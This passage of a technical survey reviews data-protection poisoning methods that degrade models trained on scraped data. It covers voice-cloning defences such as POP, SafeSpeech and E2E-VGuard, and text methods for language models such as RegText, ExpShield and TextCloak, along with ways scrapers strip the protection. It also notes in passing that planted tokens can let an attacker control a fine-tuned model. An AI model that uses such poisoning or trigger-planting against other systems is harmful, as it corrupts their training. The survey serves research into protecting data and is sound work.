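VITS, the synthesizer POP used as its example, has the first five loss terms. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal L_{\text{recon}}$ compares the model's output with the recording. $\mathcal L_{\text{kl}}$ ties the sound to the text, and $\mathcal L_{\text{dur}}$ concerns how long each speech sound should last. $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{fm}}$ come from a second network trained to distinguish synthetic from real speech. BERT-VITS2 adds the last three, which are another loss on durations, a comparison of the generated voice with the real one, and a loss for training an encoder.

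Minimizing the whole sum wastes effort. The duration loss depends on the text, so no change to the recording can lower it. Other losses exist only in some synthesizers. GlowTTS, for example, lacks $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{fm}}$, so noise fitted to them might do little to a scraper who uses GlowTTS. But generative synthesizers usually compare their output with the recording in some form. POP therefore solves only

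$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 8/255}\;\big\|\text{mel}(x)-\text{mel}(\hat x)\big\|_1.$$

Here $\text{mel}$ computes a mel-spectrogram, a grid showing how strong the sound is in each pitch band at each moment. The original recording is $x$, and $\hat x$ is the surrogate's output from the text and the altered recording $x+\delta$. As in HiddenSpeaker, the surrogate stays frozen to save time.

In *SafeSpeech*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used BERT-VITS2 to test which losses the protective noise should minimize. When they optimized noise against the different losses, the reconstruction loss fell from 98.8 to 16.7, while the others barely changed. Noise that minimized a reconstruction loss alone led to a word error rate of 81.5%, compared with 72.4% for noise that minimized the sum of all eight losses, and took 4.0 seconds per clip instead of 10.3. The gain in protection is modest, perhaps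 because the reconstruction loss was the largest of the eight and already had the most influence on the noise when they were summed.

Speech synthesis also differs from classification in that the altered recording is both an input and the output the model learns to produce. Altering a photograph changes a classifier's input but not its label. Even random noise in a recording should do some harm, because the synthesizer will learn to reproduce it.

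### How POP performed

The table gives word error rates in percent for synthesizers fine-tuned on 50 LibriTTS speakers. WaveGlow and HiFiGAN turn GlowTTS's spectrograms into sound.

| Synthesizer | Clean | Random noise | Plain error-minimizing | POP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21.9 | 32.6 | 99.7 | 127.3 |
| VITS | 27.0 | 41.8 | 116.1 | 105.6 |
| GlowTTS with WaveGlow | 31.7 | 39.9 | 102.6 | 109.8 |
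| GlowTTS with HiFiGAN | 31.0 | 36.6 | 98.7 | 100.7 |

Random noise added 6 to 15 points, so most of the damage came from the optimization. POP did better than plain error-minimizing noise on three of the four, but with rates around 100%, the speech is unintelligible with either method. The advantage was clearer for MB-iSTFT-VITS on CMU ARCTIC, a set of short sentences read by 18 people, where POP raised the rate to 97.7% and plain error-minimizing noise raised it only to 59.3%.

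The main argument for using a single shared loss was that the noise should carry over to other synthesizers, and on LibriTTS it did. Noise computed on MB-iSTFT-VITS gave VITS a word error rate of 124.0% with POP and 106.8% with the plain method, and POP also did more damage to both versions of GlowTTS. But on CMU ARCTIC, the plain noise did slightly more damage in all three cases.

Ratings from 61 listeners were consistent with the recognizer's results. On LibriTTS, they gave real speech 4.71 out of 5, MB-iSTFT-VITS clones trained on clean data 4.50, and those trained on POP's data 0.18. The optimization made no clear difference in one case, GlowTTS with HiFiGAN on CMU ARCTIC, where clones trained with random noise scored 1.58 and those trained with POP scored 1.45.

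The results for VITS and MB-iSTFT-VITS also depend on the scraper training on exactly the part of each recording that contains the noise. POP put its noise on one fixed patch, an idea borrowed from PosCUDA, and in the main experiments the scraper always trained on that patch. Normally, these models train on short excerpts chosen at random from each recording. When Zhang and colleagues trained VITS on random excerpts from 16 minutes of one person's speech, the word error rate fell from 109.6% to 63.0%. Covering the whole recording with noise raised it to 89.9% but took 7.1 seconds per clip instead of 1.9. Because owners can't control which excerpts a scraper uses, they would have to accept the longer computation.

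### SafeSpeech steers the output towards noise

SafeSpeech, from largely the same team, started from a flaw that remained when the noise minimized only the reconstruction loss. Someone who listened closely to the clones could still make out some pronunciation. SafeSpeech therefore also pushes the surrogate's output towards random noise $z$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SPEC}}=\|x'_{\text{mel}}-\hat x_{\text{mel}}\|_1+\beta\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat x_{\text{mel}},z_{\text{mel}})+\|\hat x_{\text{mel}}-z_{\text{mel}}\|_1\Big).$$

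The subscript marks mel-spectrograms, $x'$ is the altered recording, and $\beta$ is 10. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which MMGuard applied to attention, here compares the output with the noise. If a moment of output speech has 80% of its energy in one of four pitch bands and the rest spread evenly, and the noise is equally strong in all four, the divergence is about 0.67. It falls to about 0.05 if the output flattens until the strongest band holds 40%.

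Zhang and colleagues present this as error-minimizing noise, but the term multiplied by $\beta$ brings the output closer to a chosen wrong answer, much as Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted noise did with a chosen wrong class. SafeSpeech therefore arguably combines the two image methods.

To make the noise less audible, the team added a perceptual penalty, so that the full objective is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{SPEC}}+\alpha\big(\mathcal L_{\text{stoi}}+\|\text{STFT}(x')-\text{STFT}(x)\|_2\big).$$

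$\mathcal L_{\text{stoi}}$ rewards a high STOI score. The other term uses the short-time Fourier transform (STFT) to measure the change in the recording's spectrum over time. A larger $\alpha$ gives cleaner recordings and weaker protection. At the recommended $\alpha$ of 0.05, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 16.0 to 17.8 decibels, and the clone's word error rate was 84.7%. The paper's headline figure of 99.6% seems to come from the version without the penalty.

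### Five synthesizers, one speaker

For their main test, Zhang and colleagues used 134 clips of one LibriTTS speaker, about ten minutes of speech. They computed the noise on BERT-VITS2 with a limit of 8/255 and fine-tuned five synthesizers on the noisy clips. Each cell gives the cloned speech's word error rate in percent, then its speaker similarity. The error-maximizing column shows results for Fowl and colleagues' method.

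| Synthesizer | Clean | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing | AntiFake | SafeSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-VITS2 | 24.0 / 0.60 | 59.0 / 0.29 | 57.7 / 0.32 | 49.0 / 0.25 | 99.6 / 0.20 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 23.5 / 0.59 | 26.8 / 0.25 | 27.8 / 0.35 | 42.9 / 0.21 | 57.7 / −0.01 |
| MB-iSTFT-VITS | 21.3 / 0.67 | 54.7 / 0.24 | 35.2 / 0.39 | 58.4 / 0.23 | 94.7 / 0.17 |
| VITS | 20.2 / 0.65 | 72.3 / 0.24 | 50.7 / 0.40 | 63.6 / 0.22 | 93.3 / 0.18 |
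| GlowTTS | 30.7 / 0.47 | 85.0 / 0.14 | 94.8 / 0.19 | 98.4 / 0.09 | 102.4 / 0.08 |

SafeSpeech did the most damage to every model. Of the two methods from image classification, error-minimizing noise concealed the voice better on all five models, but neither consistently produced higher word error rates. With both methods, StyleTTS 2's speech was almost as intelligible as after training on clean data.

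Although Zhang and colleagues state that adversarial examples cannot withstand fine-tuning, AntiFake lowered similarity further than plain error-minimizing noise on all five synthesizers. SafeSpeech's noise was made to protect against training, but it also protected single clips from five synthesizers that copy a voice without training. The similarity of F5-TTS's copies fell from 0.885 to 0.094, and that of FishSpeech, the most resistant model, fell to 0.301. Noise that disturbs a voice's features can evidently work against both fine-tuning and copying without training.

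SafeSpeech was weaker on the 18 speakers of CMU ARCTIC. StyleTTS 2's word error rate rose only from 6.7% to 17.0%, so its speech remained easy to understand. Speaker similarity was 0.267 for StyleTTS 2 and 0.273 for BERT-VITS2, both slightly above the 0.25 threshold for a successful copy.

Before fine-tuning, BERT-VITS2 (the zero-shot baseline) had a word error rate of 100% and a similarity of 0.049. Fine-tuning on protected speech raised the similarity to 0.204, so the model probably learned a little about the voice. The baseline's word error rate is less informative because the released model could not fully load its weights for a single speaker and would have produced unintelligible speech in any case.

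Larger noise degraded BERT-VITS2's output more. With a noise limit of 4/255, its word error rate was 76.1% and its similarity was 0.302. With a limit of 16/255, the error rate rose to 105.4% and the similarity fell to 0.093.

SafeSpeech can also use a single noise pattern for all of a person's recordings, like class-wise noise on images. With a pattern computed from one clip and cut or padded to fit the others, MB-iSTFT-VITS had a word error rate of 72.5% and a similarity of 0.197. In another test on that model, separate noise for each clip gave 124.1% and 0.159. The single pattern therefore disguised the voice nearly as well but left the words clearer.

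### One protected voice among five

Scrapers often collect many voices at once, and most of their recordings will be clean. Zhang and colleagues altered the recordings of only one of five speakers, 108 of the 738 clips (14.6%), and trained BERT-VITS2 on the full set. Clones of that speaker's voice had a word error rate of 108.3% and a similarity of 0.221, compared with 16.5% and 0.686 for the other four.

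Poisoning only a small part of the dataset was enough because all of the speaker's recordings were poisoned. Huang and colleagues had found much the same with faces. The experiment did not test the harder case of a person who already has some clean recordings online, such as a politician or an actor.

The team also tried to repair the poisoned model by fine-tuning it further on clean speech from five new people. The protected speaker's word error rate dropped to 37.1%, but the similarity also fell, to 0.126. The model's speech had become clearer, but in voices closer to those of the new speakers.

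### What listeners heard

Eighty people rated SafeSpeech's results out of 5, where 1 means very hard to understand. Voice clones trained on clean recordings scored 4.68, almost the same as real speech at 4.76. Those trained on recordings with error-minimizing noise scored 2.01, and those trained on SafeSpeech's recordings scored 1.07.

The altered recordings themselves scored 3.19 for naturalness. The study's rating guide defines 3 as audible noise and delays in speech that is still understandable, so the score doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' description of the noise as imperceptible. In 98.3% of cases, listeners thought the altered and original versions came from the same speaker.

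The familiar limit of 8/255 is looser for sound than it appears. It allows each value in a waveform that runs from −1 to 1 to change by up to 0.031, about six times HiddenSpeaker's limit. At 17.8 decibels, the speech has about 60 times the power of the noise, compared with about 450 times in HiddenSpeaker's quieter version.

### Compression and denoising

MP3 compression barely weakened either method, whereas JPEG compression does weaken image poisons. With POP, VITS's word error rate fell from 109.6% to 106.7%. With SafeSpeech, BERT-VITS2's fell from 99.6% to 93.5%, although the speaker similarity rose to 0.261, just above the threshold for a copied voice. One likely reason the methods survive compression is that their noise is loud enough for MP3 to keep.

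Denoising worked better. Spectral gating, a common method that removes sound below an estimated noise level in each frequency band, lowered POP's word error rate to 83.4% and SafeSpeech's to 69.3%. DEMUCS, a neural network that separates a voice from its background, was the strongest of these countermeasures against SafeSpeech, bringing the word error rate to 57.3% and the similarity to 0.284. Zhang and colleagues suggest that denoising also removes some of the speaker's voice. Without a clone trained on denoised clean speech for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining damage the poison caused.

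Adversarial training did not help much against SafeSpeech's noise. The lowest word error rate it achieved at 8/255 was 82.5%. At 4/255, it reached 55.1%, with a similarity of 0.315.

### When the scraper has no transcript

POP and most of the SafeSpeech tests assume the scraper has an accurate transcript of each recording. Videos on YouTube or Bilibili often lack one, and commercial cloning services typically accept only audio and transcribe it themselves. In one test, Zhang and colleagues transcribed SafeSpeech's recordings with Whisper and used them to fine-tune GPT-SoVITS, a popular open-source synthesizer. The clones' similarity was 0.25, right at the threshold.

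E2E-VGuard turns the automatic transcript into a weakness. It minimizes

$$\mathcal L_{\text{asr}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{fea}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{psy}}.$$

The term $\mathcal L_{\text{asr}}$ falls as a speech recognizer's transcript gets closer to a wrong sentence chosen in advance. The sentence is meaningful, because a scraper would notice gibberish, and of suitable length, because a short one could leave the end of the true text in place. $\mathcal L_{\text{fea}}$ moves the voice's features away from the original or towards another speaker's. It uses the encoders of several synthesizers, along with the MFCCs that many sound classifiers use. The MFCCs are included to target newer synthesizers, which convert sound into discrete tokens for a language model, and changing the acoustic features is meant to change those tokens.

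This method is closer to error-maximizing than to error-minimizing noise, because the recordings are adversarial examples used as training data. It also avoids the requirement that labels stay the same, because the owner supplies no text and the scraper's own transcription software writes the wrong label. A scraper who has correct subtitles or checks the transcripts would get around that part of the protection. Zhang and colleagues report that the method works on 16 open-source synthesizers and three commercial services.

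The third term handles audibility. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking, so the noise costs nothing as long as the voice covers it:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{psy}}=\frac1F\sum_{f=1}^{F}\max\big(0,\;p_{x'-x}(f)-\theta_x(f)\big).$$

Here $p_{x'-x}(f)$ is the strength of the noise at frequency $f$, $\theta_x(f)$ is the level below which the voice hides the noise, and $F$ is the number of frequencies. If $\theta_x(f)$ is 40 decibels at some frequency, noise at 35 decibels adds nothing to the sum and noise at 46 decibels adds 6.

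*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) uses the masking level to set a hard limit on the noise and clips the noise to that limit after every step. The tool protects single clips and runs up to 45 times as fast as earlier tools. A hard limit might also suit training-time noise, since distance penalties weakened the noise on point clouds and the perceptual penalty seems to have weakened SafeSpeech.

### Instrumental music

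HarmonyCloak (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, May 2025) applies error-minimizing noise to instrumental music. Li and colleagues say the noise brings a generative model's loss on the altered music close to zero, leaving nothing to learn, so the model cannot imitate the piece's structure and style. Huang and colleagues originally explained error-minimizing noise the same way, but Yu and colleagues' work on shortcuts later called that explanation into question for images. A music generator has no class labels, so any shortcut would have to take another form.

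The noise can target a range of models, including ones that don't exist yet, according to the technology site New Atlas. Its developers argue that an AI company would need each track's settings to remove the noise, because it differs from song to song. This argument is weak, because sample-wise image noise also varies from picture to picture, and JPEG compression still removed most of its effect.

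The only listening-test results come second-hand from AI Musicpreneur, a marketing site for musicians. In a blind test with about 50 people, one audiophile noticed slight changes in two of 15 samples. If that is accurate, the noise is much less noticeable than SafeSpeech's, possibly because dense music hides noise better than a single voice does.

MusicShield, a later tool, aims to stop models from training on a piece and from editing or remixing it. Its developers claim that it needs less computation than HarmonyCloak. Editing and remixing happen when a trained model is used, so musicians, like speakers, face threats both during training and afterward.

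### Cleaning a recording before copying it

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested how much protection survives when an attacker purifies a recording before cloning the voice. Older purifiers were built for classifiers and often blurred the details that make a voice recognizable. The team's purifier first uses a diffusion model to add a little random noise to the recording and then remove it, which also removes much of the protective noise. A second diffusion model, guided by the speech sounds in the transcript, then restores the lost detail.

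Purification removed most of the protection. Automatic speaker verification accepted roughly one clone in ten as the real person without purification, and roughly three in four with it. Simple filters were much less effective at removing the protection. Designing the noise to withstand the purifier did not help much, even when the protector knew exactly how the purifier worked.

These results apply directly only to cloning from a single clip. The study tested three protections, AntiFake, AttackVC and VoiceGuard, and none is a training-time method. SafeSpeech had done fairly well against AudioPure, the best of the older purifiers in Fan and colleagues' comparison. After purification, the word error rate was 85.7% and the similarity was 0.227. But SafeSpeech's developers ran that test themselves, and the two-stage purifier is stronger than AudioPure. A scraper who fine-tunes a model also has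 plenty of time to clean the recordings.

### Background sound that people can hear

Sang and Liu (2025), in *SceneGuard*, argue that inaudible noise will always be fragile and that listeners don't mind background sound that fits the setting. A recording from an airport gets more airport noise, and one from a park gets more park noise. The protected recording is

$$x'(t)=x(t)+\gamma\,m(t)\,n(t),$$

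where $n$ is a recording of the scene, $\gamma$ sets its overall loudness, and $m(t)$, between 0 and 1, turns it up or down from moment to moment. The program adjusts $\gamma$ and $m$ for 50 rounds to make a speaker-recognition network see less resemblance between the protected and original recordings. The speech must keep between 10 and 100 times the power of the noise. SafeSpeech's noise falls in the same range, so the two differ more in the kind of sound than in its strength.

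SceneGuard lowered the similarity from 1 to 0.945. Speech remained easy to follow, with an STOI of 0.986 and a word error rate of 3.6%, but the PESQ score of 2.03 was well below the 3.0 that Sang and Liu treat as good quality. Gaussian noise of comparable strength lowered the similarity to 0.968. Scene noise without the optimization lowered it to 0.972, so the optimization accounted for about half of SceneGuard's small effect.

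Sang and Liu present these figures as protection against training, but they did not fine-tune a synthesizer because it would have taken too much computation. The 0.945 comes from comparing a person's protected recordings with the clean ones, so it does not directly measure a clone. SafeSpeech's protected recordings scored 0.859 on the same measure, which its developers offered as evidence that the voice had changed little.

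The tests of countermeasures have a similar problem. Similarity fell to about 0.90 after MP3 compression, 0.745 after denoising and 0.688 after resampling to a lower quality. Sang and Liu conclude that such processing strengthens the protection. But removing high frequencies makes any recording sound less like the original, so without clean recordings processed in the same way, the drop could come entirely from the processing.

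They did produce clones in a test of copying a voice from a single clip. Average similarity to the real speaker fell from 0.618 to 0.588, and the share of clones scoring above 0.7 fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. Those percentages would fit a test with 15 clones per condition, in which case the difference would be one clone.

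## Fine-tuning of large language models, 2024–2026

A large language model (LLM) can often do a task without being fine-tuned for it. In tests by Java and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, correctly classified 87.6% of IMDb film reviews as positive or negative before fine-tuning and 97% after fine-tuning on clean reviews. The 87.6% is a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, because the model reaches it without the owner's data.

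The better comparison is the zero-shot baseline, the model's score before fine-tuning. If this model scores 90% after fine-tuning on poisoned reviews, the scraper has gained little from them, and if it scores 80%, the scraper would have done better not to train on them. Most image studies did not need to distinguish the zero-shot baseline from guessing, because the two are the same for a network with random starting weights.

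Pretraining also weakens the poison. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with error-minimizing noise, it reached 61.82% accuracy on clean images, compared with about 20% for the network Huang and colleagues trained from scratch. Accuracy fell steadily as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* attributes the weakening to the early layers. When frozen during fine-tuning, these layers respond mainly to the coarse content of natural images and filter out most of the finer noise.

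Li and colleagues responded with BAIT, which ties the noise to wrong labels. The surrogate trains as usual on images that carry their own class's noise, but each class's noise has to make images from other classes look like that class, so it must overpower the features the pretrained network extracts from the image. With BAIT, the same ResNet-18 scored 14.40%.

Text has no fine noise to filter out, but LLMs are good at reading past small changes. In *Rendering Data Unlearnable by Exploiting LLM Alignment Mechanisms*, Zhang and Sun (2026) say that earlier text methods often fail on LLMs because the models can understand even visibly noisy text.

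### RegText's label-linked words

RegText, which Java and colleagues released in November 2024, inserts a word that is strongly associated with a text's label. It needs no surrogate model or gradients, only word counts. After removing punctuation and very common words such as "the", the program scores every word $w$ for every label $y$:

$$R(w,y)=\log_2\frac{p(w,y)^k}{p(w)\,p(y)}-\lambda\log_2(1+F_w).$$

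Here $p(w,y)$ is the share of all words in the dataset that are $w$ in a text labelled $y$, $p(w)$ and $p(y)$ are the separate shares of the word and the label, and $F_w$ is the number of times the word occurs. The first term is a version of pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance. The second term penalizes common words. Java and colleagues give three examples from film reviews: "movie" is unrelated to the label, "good" is a real sign of a positive review, and "Nolan", the kind of word RegText is meant to find, goes with praise only because critics like the director.

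The settings were $k=3$ and $\lambda=2$, and with these the formula simplifies. Let $q$ be the share of a word's occurrences that fall in texts labelled $y$, $N$ the number of words in the dataset and $F_y$ the number in texts with that label. Then

$$R(w,y)=3\log_2 q+2\log_2\frac{F_w}{1+F_w}-\log_2(N F_y).$$

The last term is the same for every word with a given label, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Without it, a word that occurs 50 times, always in negative reviews, scores −0.06. A word that occurs 10,000 times, 60% of them in negative reviews, scores −2.2, and a word that occurs only once scores −2. The penalty on common words therefore does little more than cancel the bonus that $k=3$ gives them, and the ranking depends mainly on whether a word appears with only one label. Rare words rank highest because hardly any common word does so.

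The chosen words fit this reading. Negative IMDb reviews got "boll", presumably after Uwe Boll, a director with a poor reputation, and world news got "karzai", after the Afghan president at the time.

Java and colleagues offer another explanation, that a network learns more from each occurrence of a rare word than of a common one. They trained an LSTM on several sets of reviews and tweets and found that the total gradient for a word fell as its frequency rose. But "boll" is no longer rare once RegText has added it to almost every negative review. Its rarity probably matters more at test time, because clean reviews almost never contain the word, which leaves a model that relied on it without a basis for its predictions.

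The stated budget is one inserted word per hundred, with at most ten per text and none in texts of ten words or fewer. The published examples don't match this. A 25-word news item about Formula One contains "piston" twice, or 8% of its words, although a strict 1% rule would allow no insertions in a text that short. The paper's word-overlap scores also imply that more than 1% of the words are new.

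### Below the zero-shot baseline

The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and five open models. They trained the open models with a form of LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them. Polarity is a mixture of ten tasks, such as detecting insults or judging reviews, and its test set consists of different tasks of the same kind. Each cell gives the zero-shot score in percent, then the changes in percentage points after training on clean data and on RegText's data.

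| Model | IMDb | AG News | Polarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.57: +6.22 / −4.10 | 77.89: +20.13 / +5.61 | 63.74: +8.35 / +4.22 |
| Phi-3-medium-Instruct | 93.80: +2.20 / −5.80 | 79.73: +12.27 / −10.73 | 30.22: +35.39 / +26.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.93: +23.79 / +9.08 | 34.47: +56.53 / +3.53 | 33.36: +31.30 / +12.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.60: +9.40 / −0.60 | 39.03: +40.97 / +4.97 | 58.56: +7.27 / −7.53 |
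| Mistral-7B | 87.53: +9.47 / −3.53 | 63.97: +28.03 / −10.97 | 15.44: +50.62 / +42.50 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 94.70: +2.30 / −20.70 | 81.97: +8.03 / −9.97 | 49.94: +15.17 / +7.14 |

RegText reduced the benefit of fine-tuning in all 18 cases and left the model below its zero-shot baseline in nine of them. On IMDb and AG News, the models fitted nearly 100% of the altered texts, so a scraper who checked only the training scores would not notice a problem.

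The effect was weaker on Polarity, where Mistral-7B kept 42.50 of the 50.62 points it gained from clean data. Its zero-shot score was 15.44%, far below what guessing would achieve on tasks that mostly have two possible answers. Java and colleagues counted only exact matches, so, as in MMGuard's tests, much of the gain probably came from learning the answer format, which RegText doesn't prevent.

Individual figures can be off by about ten points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.00% on AG News after training on clean articles and 90.96% after training on the same set with 3% of the articles poisoned by error-minimizing substitutions, and the poison is very unlikely to have caused a gain that large.

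Those substitutions, made with the method from *Make Text Unlearnable*, were the paper's main baseline. The comparison with RegText is not very informative, because the substitutions covered only 3% of AG News and 2% of the IMDb reviews, while RegText altered nearly every text. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's score on AG News fell further with the substitutions, to 72.21%, than with RegText. Nothing similar happened to the other five models, and the paper doesn't explain the result.

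Coverage was higher on Polarity, at 4,000 of 8,778 items. Error-minimizing substitutions there cut Llama-3.1-8B's gain from 31.30 points to 28.53, while error-maximizing substitutions cut it to 16.75. Error-minimizing substitutions were more effective on the Instruct version, cutting its gain from 7.27 points to 2.66, compared with 6.33 for error-maximizing ones.

Random synonyms, misspellings and word swaps during training partly undid RegText's effect, raising Llama-3.1-8B's gain on Polarity to 18.52 points, compared with 29.44 for clean data altered the same way. Adding clean examples to the prompt did not help. With eight clean examples, the original model scored 60.44%, and the model trained on RegText's data scored about 24 points less.

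A scraper would more likely look for the inserted word and delete it. On IMDb, RegText uses one word per label, so about 11,000 negative reviews contain "boll". In Gardner and colleagues' test for suspicious words, "boll" has a $z$ of about 100, and 5 would be enough to flag it.

*LoRA Users Beware* (2025) treats the same weakness as a security problem. Stray tokens, such as leftover markup, can happen to correlate with the labels in a fine-tuning set, and an attacker could plant such tokens to control the resulting model. The paper covers only classification because an LLM generating free text can output any word in its vocabulary, which makes it hard to tell meaningful parts of the input from spurious ones. RegText is also limited to classification, since it needs labels to attach its words to.

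### ExpShield and the memorization of one text

LLMs sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word, which is a problem if the data include medical records or copyrighted articles. In *ExpShield*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) try to stop a model from memorizing one particular text without making the model worse at anything else, so the protected text is not meant to be an unlearnable example.

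One method is based on the idea that memorization depends mostly on hard-to-predict tokens, such as an unusual name or a drug dose. A model can guess the end of "thank you very much" from general knowledge of English, but it has to memorize a phone number. To find these tokens, the data owner runs the text through GPT-2, a small public model, and picks the tokens to which GPT-2 assigns the lowest probability.

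Liu and colleagues tested this with membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in the training data. They measured the attack's success by AUC, here the chance that a training text gets a higher score than a text the model never saw. Deleting the hardest 40% of tokens before training reduced the AUC to 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing, while deleting a random 40% left it at 0.68.

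An owner can't delete words from a web page without spoiling it, so ExpShield adds text that readers don't see. One version inserts random words and hides them with the page's styling. The more effective version puts invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces, inside the hard-to-predict words. "Language" still looks the same, but GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into four tokens instead of one. The model then learns to predict the fragments and trains less on the original word.

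The budget is the number of added tokens divided by the length of the original text, so a budget of 1 doubles the text. In the tests, 10% of the training texts were protected. The table gives the AUC of the strongest of several attacks. "Tampered" means the attacker had altered the pretrained model to make it memorize more.

| Data and model | Unprotected | Budget 0.4 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
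| Doctor–patient conversations, GPT-2 | 0.888 | 0.594 | 0.590 |
| Doctor–patient conversations, tampered GPT-2 | 0.953 | 0.587 | 0.550 |
| Enron emails, OPT-350M | 0.997 | 0.892 | 0.684 |
| News articles, tampered OPT-125M | 0.998 | 0.890 | 0.621 |
| Doctor–patient conversations, Llama-2-7B | 0.986 | 0.753 | 0.630 |
| Image captions, BLIP-2 | 1.000 | 0.551 | 0.519 |

The headline figure, a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, is one of the better results. On the emails and news articles, an attacker still did well unless the owner doubled the length of the text.

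Liu and colleagues also compare each text's rank with and without training on it, because an average can hide a few badly exposed texts. Suppose that 20% of comparable texts are at least as easy to predict as a given text before the model is trained on it, and only 1% are afterward. The text's "exploitation" is then $\ln(0.20/0.01)\approx 3$. A perfect defence would keep exploitation at zero or below. On the doctor–patient conversations, the invisible characters kept it below 0.5 for every protected text, so each text's rank improved by a factor of less than 1.7.

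Liu and colleagues also chose the inserted tokens by optimization. Tokens that lowered the loss around the hard words and tokens that raised it each reduced the AUC from 0.888 to 0.788, so the opposite aims had the same effect, as they had on images.

Although ExpShield isn't meant to harm models, GPT-2 learned nothing useful from protected texts. Fine-tuning it on unprotected conversations lowered its perplexity on unseen text from 65.4 to 38.3, where lower perplexity means better prediction. When 80% of the conversations were protected at a budget of 1, perplexity was 49.2, slightly worse than the 46.9 from leaving those 80% out. When every conversation was protected, the model ended up worse than before fine-tuning, so ExpShield acts as an unlearnable-example method at full coverage.

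A scraper can remove the protection by deleting invisible characters. Liu and colleagues concede this but argue that checking hundreds of billions of tokens is a burden and that a company worried about lawsuits would rather drop the marked pages. The first argument is weak because a company already has to process every character to turn text into tokens, so one more filter would add little work. Hidden words are harder to remove than invisible characters, but reading the text from a screenshot of the page would exclude both. Liu and colleagues consider that too costly for large-scale scraping.

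### Poisoning data without class labels

People often fine-tune LLMs to solve problems, follow instructions or write code, using data that have no short list of labels. Poisoning methods from 2026 deal with this. Zhang and Sun add disclaimers to the data, designed to trigger the behaviour that a model learned in alignment, the training meant to make it safe and helpful. *Train in Vain* (Xiao, Wang and Chen) poisons collections of code while keeping the programs working.

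The third is TextCloak, which Zhao and colleagues, who also developed MMGuard, released in July. They call it the first unlearnable-example framework designed for LLMs, but Zhang and Sun's paper appeared in January.

TextCloak uses one LLM to rewrite training data for another. The rewriter, based on Llama-3-8B, receives a batch of questions with their answers and rewords only the questions, leaving any multiple-choice options unchanged. It is prompted to add small hints and changes of framing that a model might learn to depend on, without giving away the answer. In the paper's example, the rewriter inserts "After locating the other endpoint" into a geometry problem.

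At first the rewriter has no idea which hints do harm, so it learns by trial and error:

1. It writes four versions of the same batch.
2. For each version, a fresh copy of the surrogate, Qwen3-8B, takes one LoRA training step on the rewritten questions.
3. The program measures that copy's loss on eight clean questions from outside the batch (four for code).
4. The rewriter becomes more likely to produce versions like those with the highest rewards.

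The reward is

$$r=\mathcal L_{\text{eval}}+\min(0,\,S_{\text{sem}}-0.9)+\min(0,\,S_{\text{nat}}-0.9).$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{eval}}$ is the loss on the clean questions. $S_{\text{sem}}$ is the similarity in meaning between the original and rewritten text, measured with a small language model. $S_{\text{nat}}$ compares their perplexities and equals 1 if the rewritten text is at least as predictable as the original. A version loses reward only if $S_{\text{sem}}$ or $S_{\text{nat}}$ falls below 0.9.

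Suppose the four versions lead to losses of 1.10, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.40, but the last has a similarity of only 0.70. Its penalty of 0.20 reduces its reward to 1.20. The average reward is also 1.20, so only the third version is above average, and the rewriter shifts towards it and away from the first. This method is group-relative policy optimization, a common way to train LLMs by reinforcement learning.

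### Held-out error instead of training loss

Error-minimizing methods degrade a model by getting it to learn a shortcut. This is reasonable to expect when a network starts from random weights, because it has no other way to reach a low loss so quickly. A pretrained LLM may already have a low loss on a question because it learned the answer in pretraining. Editing the question to lower the loss further might even make it clearer, which would not protect the data.

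TextCloak rewards the damage itself, so it has to solve the two-level problem that image researchers had replaced with easier ones. It tries a few rewrites and compares the results. Unlike the meta-gradient attack on graphs, it therefore needs no gradients through the surrogate's training. This estimate of the damage is crude, because one training step barely changes a model with 8 billion parameters and eight questions are a small test.

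### Results on Qwen3-8B

Zhao and colleagues compared TextCloak with the earlier text methods on six datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science questions), MATH (competition problems), MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects), RACE (reading comprehension), HumanEval (programming tasks) and MedQA (medical exam questions). The table gives the percentage of clean test items that Qwen3-8B got right. "Random words" are five randomly drawn tokens added to the end of each question, and MEM is the five-word version of the trigger method for captioned images.

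| Dataset | Zero-shot | Clean | Random words | Word substitution | MEM | RegText | TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 78.7 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 91.4 | 90.8 | 91.3 | 37.7 |
| MATH | 20.7 | 38.5 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 36.3 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 39.9 |
| RACE | 76.6 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 87.1 | 88.3 | 86.1 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 74.0 | 80.2 | 74.0 | 77.1 | 74.0 | 79.2 | 72.9 |
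| MedQA | 63.6 | 67.3 | 62.8 | 63.4 | 63.2 | 64.6 | 41.2 |
| Average | 58.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 51.7 |

TextCloak lowered the average by 17.7 points. None of the earlier methods lowered it by as much as 3 points, and the random words did slightly more harm than any of them. Any advantage the designed triggers have on classification tasks or captioned images doesn't carry over to these tasks.

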